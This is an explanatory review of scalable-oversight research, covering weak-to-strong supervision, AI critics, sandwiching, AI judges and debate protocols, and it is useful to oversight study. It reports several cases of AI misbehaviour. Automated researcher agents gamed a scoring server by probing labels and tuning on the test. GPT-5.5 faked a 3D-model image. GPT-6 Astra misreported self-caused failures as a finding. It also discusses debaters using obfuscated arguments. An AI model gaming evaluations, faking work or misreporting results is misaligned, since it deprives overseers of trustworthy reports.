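The filter needs true labels for some related task. It carried over between benchmarks with the same format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It therefore suits fields where people can check some questions reliably and need help with others of the same kind.

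When nobody can supply true labels for a related task, developers might rely on agreement among labellers. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) build on the theory of neighbouring examples to select labels for the individual steps of an AI system's reasoning about genes. They sort the steps by whether several automatic labellers agree on each one and whether they also agree on the 20 steps most similar to it. This can reveal isolated disagreements, but not a mistake that all the labellers share.

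### AI systems as weak-to-strong researchers

Weak-to-strong supervision methods can be scored numerically, so AI systems can search for better ones on their own. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own workspaces, a shared forum and a server that scored their results. The task was to improve a model with four billion parameters using a teacher with half a billion. Both models had to predict which of two chat replies was better.

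Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. The AI researchers then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The AI researchers had an advantage in this comparison because they worked for a combined 800 hours and could invent new methods, while the humans tuned existing ones.

One of the best AI-designed methods, which recovered 0.93, began with a probe like the one that Burns, Ye and colleagues had trained without human labels. It gave more weight to the teacher's labels where the probe agreed with them. It then adjusted the student to give confident answers that didn't depend on the order of the two replies, so if the student gave reply A a 90% chance of being better when A came first, it would do the same when A came second. Another method, which recovered 0.78, estimated which of the teacher's labels were likely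 to be wrong and corrected them before training.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates the progress. The AI researchers could submit as many results as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others worked out true labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, some skipped the teacher and ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, says the team detected and disqualified such entries, but Wen and colleagues admit they had not predicted any of these tricks.

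Results on new tasks are better evidence. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The code result was about twice the human baseline. Another method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

The researchers then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the margin of error. They suspect they did not draw out the model's own preferences well enough, since they asked only for a one-letter choice between replies. They did not test Sonnet 4 with the method that had scored 0.97, so the result does not show that this method would fail there.

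### Learning without labels

The best of these methods relied heavily on what the student already knew. *Unsupervised elicitation* goes further by using no outside labels. Developers instead look for answers that the model gives confidently and that are consistent with one another. Wen and colleagues included such a method among those they tuned by hand, none of which recovered more than 0.23 of the gap on the chat task.

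Nothing in this approach prevents it from learning a consistent falsehood instead of the truth, as the earlier probes did when they learned Alice's opinions. A few true labels could reveal the error if they included questions that Alice got wrong.

It may also fail when one answer is much more common than the other. Burns and colleagues got poor results from rewarding confidence in that case. Their datasets were balanced, but in practice a developer looking for a particular security flaw might expect to find it in one program in a thousand. If the method assumed that half of the programs were faulty, it would raise hundreds of false alarms for each real flaw.

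A third difficulty is that the model may have no clear answer to draw out. The automated researchers' method that harmed performance on code relied on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. On Anthropic's production data, the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. In both cases, either the model had too little knowledge for the method to use, or the researchers had not found a way to draw it out.

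### Learning hard tasks from easy ones

Another option is to train the model only on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it applies what it learns to harder ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. This approach avoids wrong labels, but the training questions then differ from those that matter most.

Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how people perform. They trained models on correctly labelled easy puzzles, in one case only those rated up to 800. The models improved on average, often even on puzzles rated 1,500 or more. But on puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

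Large models often did well on language tasks after training only on easy examples, though harder examples generally led to higher accuracy. The training sets all had the same number of examples and only true labels, so the difference in accuracy came from the difficulty of the examples.

*Trust Functions* combines the two approaches in its mathematics experiments. The filter learned to recognise correct answers on relatively easy problems and then selected labels on a harder set, where 69% of the labels it kept were right. It was more reliable on the easier set, where 95% of the answers it selected were right, though that was a separate test with a different teacher.

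Training on easy questions still cannot favour an honest model over a human simulator, since both match correct labels.

### How well the analogy holds

Burns and colleagues say their experiment may be easier than supervising a system more capable than people, in part because human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. Little in their student models' training would have taught them how a small language model goes wrong, but a model trained on human writing has seen many human mistakes. The method can fail badly when copying is easy, as it did in the test where the question included the teacher's verdict.

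They reply that the confidence term still helped on several tasks in that test, and that other experiments could come closer to the real problem. One such experiment would have young schoolchildren label data for the strongest available models. That would test human errors directly, since researchers know the answers to questions an eight-year-old cannot answer. It would not show whether experts' mistakes on the hardest questions are equally easy to correct.

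The students may also have seen the answers, or people reasoning towards them, in their initial training. GPT-4's training data probably contained science questions similar to the test questions, and it certainly contained chess games between strong players. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge would not come from human examples like these, and might be harder to draw out.

To address this, Burns and colleagues used image models called DINO, which had learned from pictures without any category labels. They trained a simple classifier, the student, on DINO's features using labels from AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling. The student could therefore outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers beforehand. But people easily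 recognise the objects in these images, so the experiment does not show that the method can draw out knowledge that people lack.

The most basic limitation is that researchers can calculate the gap recovered only on tasks with true labels, which are the tasks that least need the method. Li and Cai prove that, for some students, even unlimited unlabelled data is not enough to determine whether training on a teacher's labels helped.

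Supporters answer that true labels are needed to develop a method, but not to use it. Burns and colleagues left GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of their tuning to test whether their methods worked on a new model and new tasks. Each successful transfer makes the next one more plausible. But transfer can be uneven. One of the automated researchers' methods recovered nearly the whole gap on mathematics and less than half of it on code.

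A good score in these experiments also does not show that a reward model is safe to train against. Burns and colleagues measured how often reward models predicted raters' choices, but did not train an assistant with them. They left several questions for later work, including whether the reward models would stay accurate if an assistant were trained heavily against them.

Their goal for the method is also limited to aligning the first model able to do alignment research. They expect this model to be only moderately more capable than people, and they want to use it to help align its successors. This plan assumes that the model will not already be deceiving its developers, and that AI progress will be gradual enough to leave time for the work.

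The automated researchers are an early version of that plan, and they could check their progress against true labels. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose problems with public benchmarks partly for this reason. They cite a warning that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may judge the work poorly and miss its errors.

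## AI critics and assistants for a human judge

In weak-to-strong supervision, developers accept a weak judge's labels and rely on the student to improve on them. They can also try to improve the labels by giving the judge an AI assistant, which points out possible mistakes in an answer or responds to the judge's questions about it. This is a form of *scalable oversight*, a term for methods meant to let a weaker judge correctly supervise a more capable system.

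### Why an error is easier to judge once someone points it out

A mistake that takes a long search to find may take only a few seconds to confirm. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a logic puzzle. The task is to set nine variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause holds if at least one of its parts is true. One proposed answer makes *g* true and makes *a* and *f* false. The critique cites a single clause, "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*". All three parts are false, so the judge can reject the answer without checking the rest of the list.

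*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. A user asks ChatGPT for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path starts with the folder's path. A hurried rater might well approve it, since every file in the folder passes this check.

An AI critic flags that some files outside the folder may also pass, because another folder can have a similar name. The rater can test this with the path `/safedir_private/passwords`, which starts with the right characters but leads to a different folder. The test shows the rater that the function is unsafe, without requiring them to know about this kind of attack beforehand or to trust the critic.

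The critic also mentions symbolic links, files that redirect to another location, and recommends using `os.path.commonpath` instead. That check solves the problem of similar names, but it compares only the text of the paths, so on its own it would still allow a link inside the folder that leads outside it. The rater therefore has to judge the suggested fix separately from the reported error.

Critiques help a judge more with rejecting answers than with approving them. One broken clause is enough to reject an answer to the puzzle, but approving it requires knowing that every clause holds. If the critic reports no errors, that is evidence that the answer is right only if the critic usually finds errors when they exist.

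### What early critics found

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the setting was a video game, which a reader could confirm from the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

The researchers then asked people to list as many faults as they could in summaries. People who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more faults than people who worked alone, in roughly the same time. To check that people weren't just accepting the model's suggestions, the researchers included summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writers later judged which criticisms were valid.

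| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques helped people find more flaws without noticeably lowering the share of their criticisms that were valid. Because people made more criticisms overall, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

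The model also seemed to detect some flaws that it could not describe. Saunders and colleagues compared its ability to tell good summaries from bad ones with its ability to write critiques that identified the problem, and found no clear sign that the gap closed in larger models. This limits how much critics can help, because a judge who is given a low score without a stated flaw to check can only trust or ignore the score.

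Two years later, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to critique code. Raters have trouble judging a critique if they don't know what is wrong with the program, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe them. The same contractors then ranked critiques of that code, and because they knew about at least one bug, they could see whether a critique had caught it.

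CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers, though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know the library involved.

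The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of these cases. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

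The 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, so it isn't the error rate of the whole dataset. The critic both picked out suspicious answers and told the contractor what to look for, and the comparison with 6% doesn't separate these effects. It also doesn't show that every lower rating was deserved. Still, McAleese and colleagues found hundreds of errors this way in labels OpenAI had already collected for training.

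### False alarms

CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to identify the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. After contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they were about as thorough as before and contained fewer false claims, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

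False alarms become a larger share of a critic's reports as the model under review improves. Suppose a critic reports a serious bug in 80% of programs that have one and in 20% of programs that don't. If 30% of programs have a serious bug, about 63% of the reports are right. If only 2% do, fewer than 8% are right. A rater who accepts the reports without checking them will then reject many correct programs for each faulty one.

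If a critic repeatedly makes the same plausible but false complaint, raters may accept it and introduce a systematic error into the labels. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but they did not test this by training a model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, because that would have been expensive.

Later AI critics have done well even against human experts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. Former journal editors, who did not know which reviews were by AI, preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, as did an AI judge. The AI judge's preference is weak evidence by itself because it may favour AI writing, but the editors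 had no such reason for bias. However, the editors judged how useful the reviews seemed, and a review can seem useful even if some of its criticisms are false.

Critics can also work without a human judge. The Decoder reports on a test in which AI agents did freelance jobs. A second agent reviewed each result like a demanding client, and the first agent then revised it. Even with this help, the agents fell short of professional quality on most projects.

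### Sandwiching

To test whether AI assistance leads people to the truth, researchers need questions that those people cannot answer reliably but experts can. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts use the model to do a task as well as they can without help from experts, who then check the results. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that experts can find their mistakes.

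*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simple version, run at Anthropic with existing answer keys in place of experts. People answered four-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. The QuALITY stories are about 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes for each question, too little to read the whole story. They could discuss the questions with a chatbot however they liked.

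| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time, to spot contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation that supported the answer and then searched for it in the story.

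The experiment had only five participants per task, and the researchers excluded one from each who did better alone than the model did (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They had a good reason, since sandwiching requires people who lack the relevant ability, but the exclusions also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants learned the right answer after each question, but nobody could give them that feedback on a superhuman model's work. Even with the model's help, they couldn't reliably tell when they were right. On MMLU questions where the four remaining participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was correct only 81% of the time.

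### Why deference is not oversight

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that longer ones were associated with lower accuracy on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. The conversations may not have done any harm, since people would talk longer about harder questions. But if cross-examining the model had been the main source of the improvement, one would expect longer conversations to look more useful.

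Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model. A rough calculation shows how much this could achieve. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess among the four options. A score of 57.2% then means that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they gave those answers themselves and copied the model on the rest, and the model was right 57.2% of the time on both kinds of question, they would score

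0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%.

The actual figure was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because people often have partial knowledge and the model probably does better on questions that people also find easy. But people could have gained this much without catching any of the model's mistakes.

For QuALITY, the same calculation predicts 72% accuracy, but participants achieved 76.8%. The reanalysis also found no link between conversation length and accuracy on this task. Participants could check quotations against the story, so they may have done some real verification. But a five-point gap with four participants is weak evidence.

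Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with 192 participants to test assistance where people had little knowledge of their own. Each participant answered four difficult two-option questions after an open conversation with a model. Half the participants first read a one-turn debate, with one AI-written argument for each answer.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People who talked to a model | 69% |
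| People who read both arguments and talked to a model | 73% |

The six-point loss without the arguments was statistically significant, but the two-point loss with them was not. According to the longer version of the paper, the arguments did make participants more accurate on questions the model got wrong. The comparison with the model alone is somewhat uncertain. According to the conference version, participants talked to GPT-3.5, but the longer version gives 75% as GPT-4's score on the questions. If both are correct, some of the loss may have come from talking to a weaker model.

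Copying a better-informed model is often sensible for someone who only wants the right answer, but it fails as oversight. A judge who defers to the model accepts its false answers as readily as its true ones, so rewards based on the judge's verdicts would not favour true answers.

If a judge copies a model that is 95% accurate, the judge's labels will also be 95% accurate, which could look excellent even though they repeat every one of the model's mistakes. A judge who knows something about the subject can improve on the model's score, as the MMLU participants may have done, but the improvement shrinks as the questions go further beyond what people know. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any method of oversight with simply deferring to the model, and testing whether the method still works as questions get harder and models improve.

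### Reducing a disagreement to something a judge can check

A judge who cannot assess a whole argument may be able to assess the point on which it depends. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this point the *crux* and has two models with different answers look for it. In each round, both models read the other's argument, identify the crux, and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and the judge then gives a verdict.

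The question from the physics audit about a particle on a spring shows what a crux might look like. Two models could disagree over whether a particle with less than critical friction can return to its resting point sooner than one with critical friction. Their crux might be whether the critically damped particle ever reaches that point. If it starts from rest at a distance of 1, its distance after time *t* is (1 + *ωt*)e^(−*ωt*), where *ω* is a positive constant. A judge who could not have solved the problem can still see that this distance is never zero.

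The judges in this experiment were weaker AI models, not people. On three sets of expert-level questions, they were right 62.1% of the time after this procedure and 49.2% of the time after a debate in which each debater had to defend its original answer. The experiment covered questions on which at least one debater started with the right answer, so after the debate the judges did about as well as if they had picked between the two answers at random.

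The procedure's accuracy may not depend much on the judge. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the models agree. Suppose the models agree on the right answer in 60% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 15%, and remain divided in 25%. A judge who tosses a coin in the divided cases will be right 72.5% of the time overall, and one who decides them all correctly will be right only 85% of the time. Most of the accuracy comes from the models correcting each other. When they agree on a false answer, which the paper calls an "agreement trap", the judge has no dispute to examine. The paper also assumes that the models honestly look for the truth. If they don't, the judge may again end up deferring to them.

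Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, avoid this assumption by counting only checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model behaves. Suppose a model claims that the product of two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, is *C*. A person can pick a random list *x* of zeros and ones and check whether *A*(*Bx*) equals *Cx*, which takes far less work than redoing the multiplication. A wrong *C* has at most a one in two chance of passing. Its chance of passing five such checks, each with a new random list, is at most 1/32, or about 3%.

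Human error limits the number of useful checks. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and any failed check leads to rejection, a true claim's chance of passing five checks could be as low as 77%. Zhang and colleagues work out how many checks keep the risks of rejecting a true claim and accepting a false one acceptably low. They tested the general approach only with AI models in the human's role. Answers that passed were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. For many claims, such as a medical diagnosis or the interpretation of a text, there is also no known set of checks with a guaranteed chance of catching an error.

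### When the assistant becomes the judge

If people usually accept an assistant's verdict, developers may let it judge alone to save time. But the assistant may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions wrongly. An independent judge that catches 80% of those errors leaves 2% of all answers wrong and undetected. A similar model that makes half of the same mistakes would miss that half and catch only 80% of the rest, leaving 6%.

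Kohli's nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges, which suggests that AI judges often make the same errors. Using a more capable judge may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more.

AI judges may also favour their own work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

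A model can favour its own work without recognising it. If it judges the work by the same standards it used to produce it, it will tend to approve. An example from the research organisation Epoch AI shows how this could happen. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the model Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a new chart. The model's chart was cluttered, while a human designer's was simple and clear. A judge that shared Fable's idea of a good chart would probably miss the fault.

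The size of the bias seems to depend on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models with different trained characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Stories have no correct answer, so a small bias in scoring them doesn't rule out shared mistakes about facts.

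An independent judge can still fail if it doesn't see enough of the work. The Decoder describes a freelance project in which GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a 3D model. A judge would have to open the model's file and inspect its geometry to catch this. In a pilot experiment in Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the tested models' abilities. A judge that read only the written report could easily accept that finding.

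### When people and AI do better together

A human judge improves on an AI system's accuracy only if they correct more of its answers than they spoil. On two-option questions, let *m* be the system's accuracy, and suppose that the judge rejects a share *a* of its false answers and a share *b* of its correct ones. The judge helps if

(1 − *m*)*a* > *mb*, or *a*/*b* > *m*/(1 − *m*).

If the system is 75% accurate, the judge must be more than three times as likely to reject a false answer as a correct one. At 95% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 19, and at 99% it must exceed 99.

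Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, as Recchia and colleagues recount. People and AI systems working together usually outperformed either alone if the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the system alone if the system was better. Overall, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, though this was no longer clear in the studies from 2022 and 2023. On average, working together led to losses in decision-making and gains in content creation.

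In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the gain came when people and the model scored equally on MMLU but probably knew different things. Contractors working with CriticGPT had another advantage, because they could check each reported bug by reading or running the code. They removed false reports without finding all the real bugs themselves.

The order of work may also matter. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams did worse when people saw the AI system's answer before trying the problem themselves, and some of their participants asked the model for individual facts first so that a false answer would not sway them. But trying the problem first does not always make people more accurate than the AI. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants recorded their own estimates before they saw GPT-4's answers, and still ended up no more accurate than GPT-4.

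## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

An AI assistant can mislead the judge it is supposed to help, and a judge who defers to it will not notice. In *debate*, two AI systems with opposing interests each defend their own answer and look for flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find the flaws alone.

### The rules

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic procedure. Two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each debater for winning. After training, developers can use the opening answer without running the debate.

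Neither debater has to argue for a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. To win, a debater only has to expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. This keeps debates short, because they follow one disputed point instead of covering everything relevant to the question.

Suppose a user asks where to go on holiday, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening early might have chosen wrongly, so the debate continues until the losing side has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

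Debate can also settle a question that the judge could not answer alone. Suppose the judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but cannot count all the primes up to 100. Debater A claims there are 26, when there are 25. A must give a count for each half of the range, and debater B picks the half to dispute. They repeat this until one number is left, which the judge can test.

| Range in dispute | A's count for the lower part | A's count for the upper part | Part that B disputes |
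|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 | 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 6 | 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 2 | 3 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 1 | 1 | 91 |

A's counts have to add up, so if the total is false, the count for at least one part must be false too. B can dispute a false part at each split until only one number remains. Here that number is 91, which A claims is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and B wins. If A had claimed the true total of 25 and given true counts, the last number would have supported A whichever ranges B disputed. For the primes up to a trillion, the debate would need only about 40 splits, and the judge would still test a single number.

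### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues use the theory of computation to describe how far this could go. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, *H* can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI system proposes a solution *x* to question *q* and *H* only has to check it, the class grows to NP. If a second system then looks for an objection *y*, the judge can settle questions of the form

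∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which asks whether there is a solution *x* that survives every possible objection *y*.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof is short because theorists had already shown that every PSPACE question can be written as an alternating formula of this kind. PSPACE includes the prime count and the question of who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

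The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for essentially the same class of questions, the number of transcript entries a judge must look up grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of look-ups.

These results assume that training produces debaters that play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final step. Irving and colleagues call the theory an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. For human judges, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can test.

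They also list reasons why the claim might fail. A judge may accept a falsehood they already believe, and the truth may depend on concepts the judge does not have. The claim may also fail for questions that involve chance. Suppose a debater presents a forecast in which 20 coin tosses all come up heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so a debate that narrows to one toss reveals no error, although the whole sequence has a chance of about one in a million.

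### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, B could always tell which of A's counts was false. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that real debaters often cannot identify the false claim. They ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, and fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, dishonest debaters would make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question a separate copy of the debater, which would not know how the debate had continued and so could not adjust its answers to fit.

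They had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but neither can find the fatal error in it.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A fast mathematical test shows that it is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and offers two sub-claims, that it has no factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but would have to find a factor to say which, and to keep doing so as the ranges shrink. Finding one would take far too much computation.

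The honest debater can only reply that the argument has an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct proof. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell the two apart, because every step of the correct proof is right and so is almost every step of the obfuscated argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will find the error 1% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 900.

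A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument because factoring is known to be hard. But in the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano could not find a reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied.

They concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not matter. In complexity theory terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a fast randomised procedure can check. Many things that experts know may fall outside these limits. For example, a physicist can be justifiably confident in an answer because of long experience, but unable to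 write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. One AI system, the *prover*, breaks its argument into sub-claims. The other, the *estimator*, only states how probable each sub-claim is. The prover then picks a sub-claim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim, and in the last round human judgement settles the bet.

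Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 if the sub-claim is true (nine times in ten) and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator avoids defeat by honestly admitting this uncertainty, an admission that would have lost it the debate under the original rules.

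Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any prover without needing too much more computing power than the prover has. The estimator needs only probabilities that the prover cannot tell apart from the truth, so it does not have to know which sub-claims are true.

An estimator that may give low probabilities to everything could also defeat true arguments. The honest prover is therefore guaranteed to win only if its argument is *stable*. Suppose each sub-claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being changed from its true value. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*,

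P(conclusion changes) ≤ *ρε*.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the prover concludes that most studies support it. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies is enough to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims to hold, *ρ* is 10, because if each has a 10% chance of error, one of them could be false every time.

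An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels into which the argument divides, so the guarantee weakens quickly as *ρ* grows. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for the chain of ten. The estimator's errors must be smaller than this minimum, and the computation it needs grows with the inverse square of the error it allows, so the chain of ten needs about 1,500 times as much computation as the drug example. Each extra sub-claim per step also multiplies the computation by more than eight, so the theorem is practical only for arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

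The prover must also be able to answer every sub-claim correctly, which brings back part of the original problem. An AI system that knows the answer may still lose if it can't break its reasoning into steps that it can also answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol fails by rejecting true arguments, while false ones still lose on average. The definition of stability in the first version of their paper caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

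### Early experiments and hidden information

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, a small network, saw only the pixels that the debaters chose to reveal, one at a time. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen in a debate. In those debates, the debater arguing for the wrong digit had to name it at the start. When that debater could change its digit to suit the revealed pixels, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%.

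A debater could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed. The judge also had far less information than the debaters, and later gains from debate depended heavily on this difference in information.

Most later experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge. The difference in the judge's accuracy shows how much the opponent contributes. Accuracy under consultancy depends on who chooses the consultant's answer. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time if researchers assign it the wrong answer half of the time, but 75% of the time if it chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time. Debate can therefore look better than it is when the consultant has to defend answers it would not have given.

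In 2022, short debates between people failed to help judges answer questions about the long stories in QuALITY. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* recounts that Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters, who could read a story that the judge could not, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, also hid the story from the judge but used stronger AI debaters. Debate then helped both human and AI judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

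Debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the story themselves. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenton and colleagues found that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

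Some of the early gains from debate came from debaters quoting text the judge couldn't see, which left the judge little need to weigh arguments. Hidden text is only a rough stand-in for superhuman knowledge, because a judge can understand a quoted sentence from a story but may not understand a superhuman argument even after seeing all of it.

### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with no hidden text to draw on, in three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. The experiment had 507 participants across five versions. About half held a false general belief about their subject, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each participant answered before and after the debate.

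| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate alone and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. The improvement on related points could easily be due to chance.

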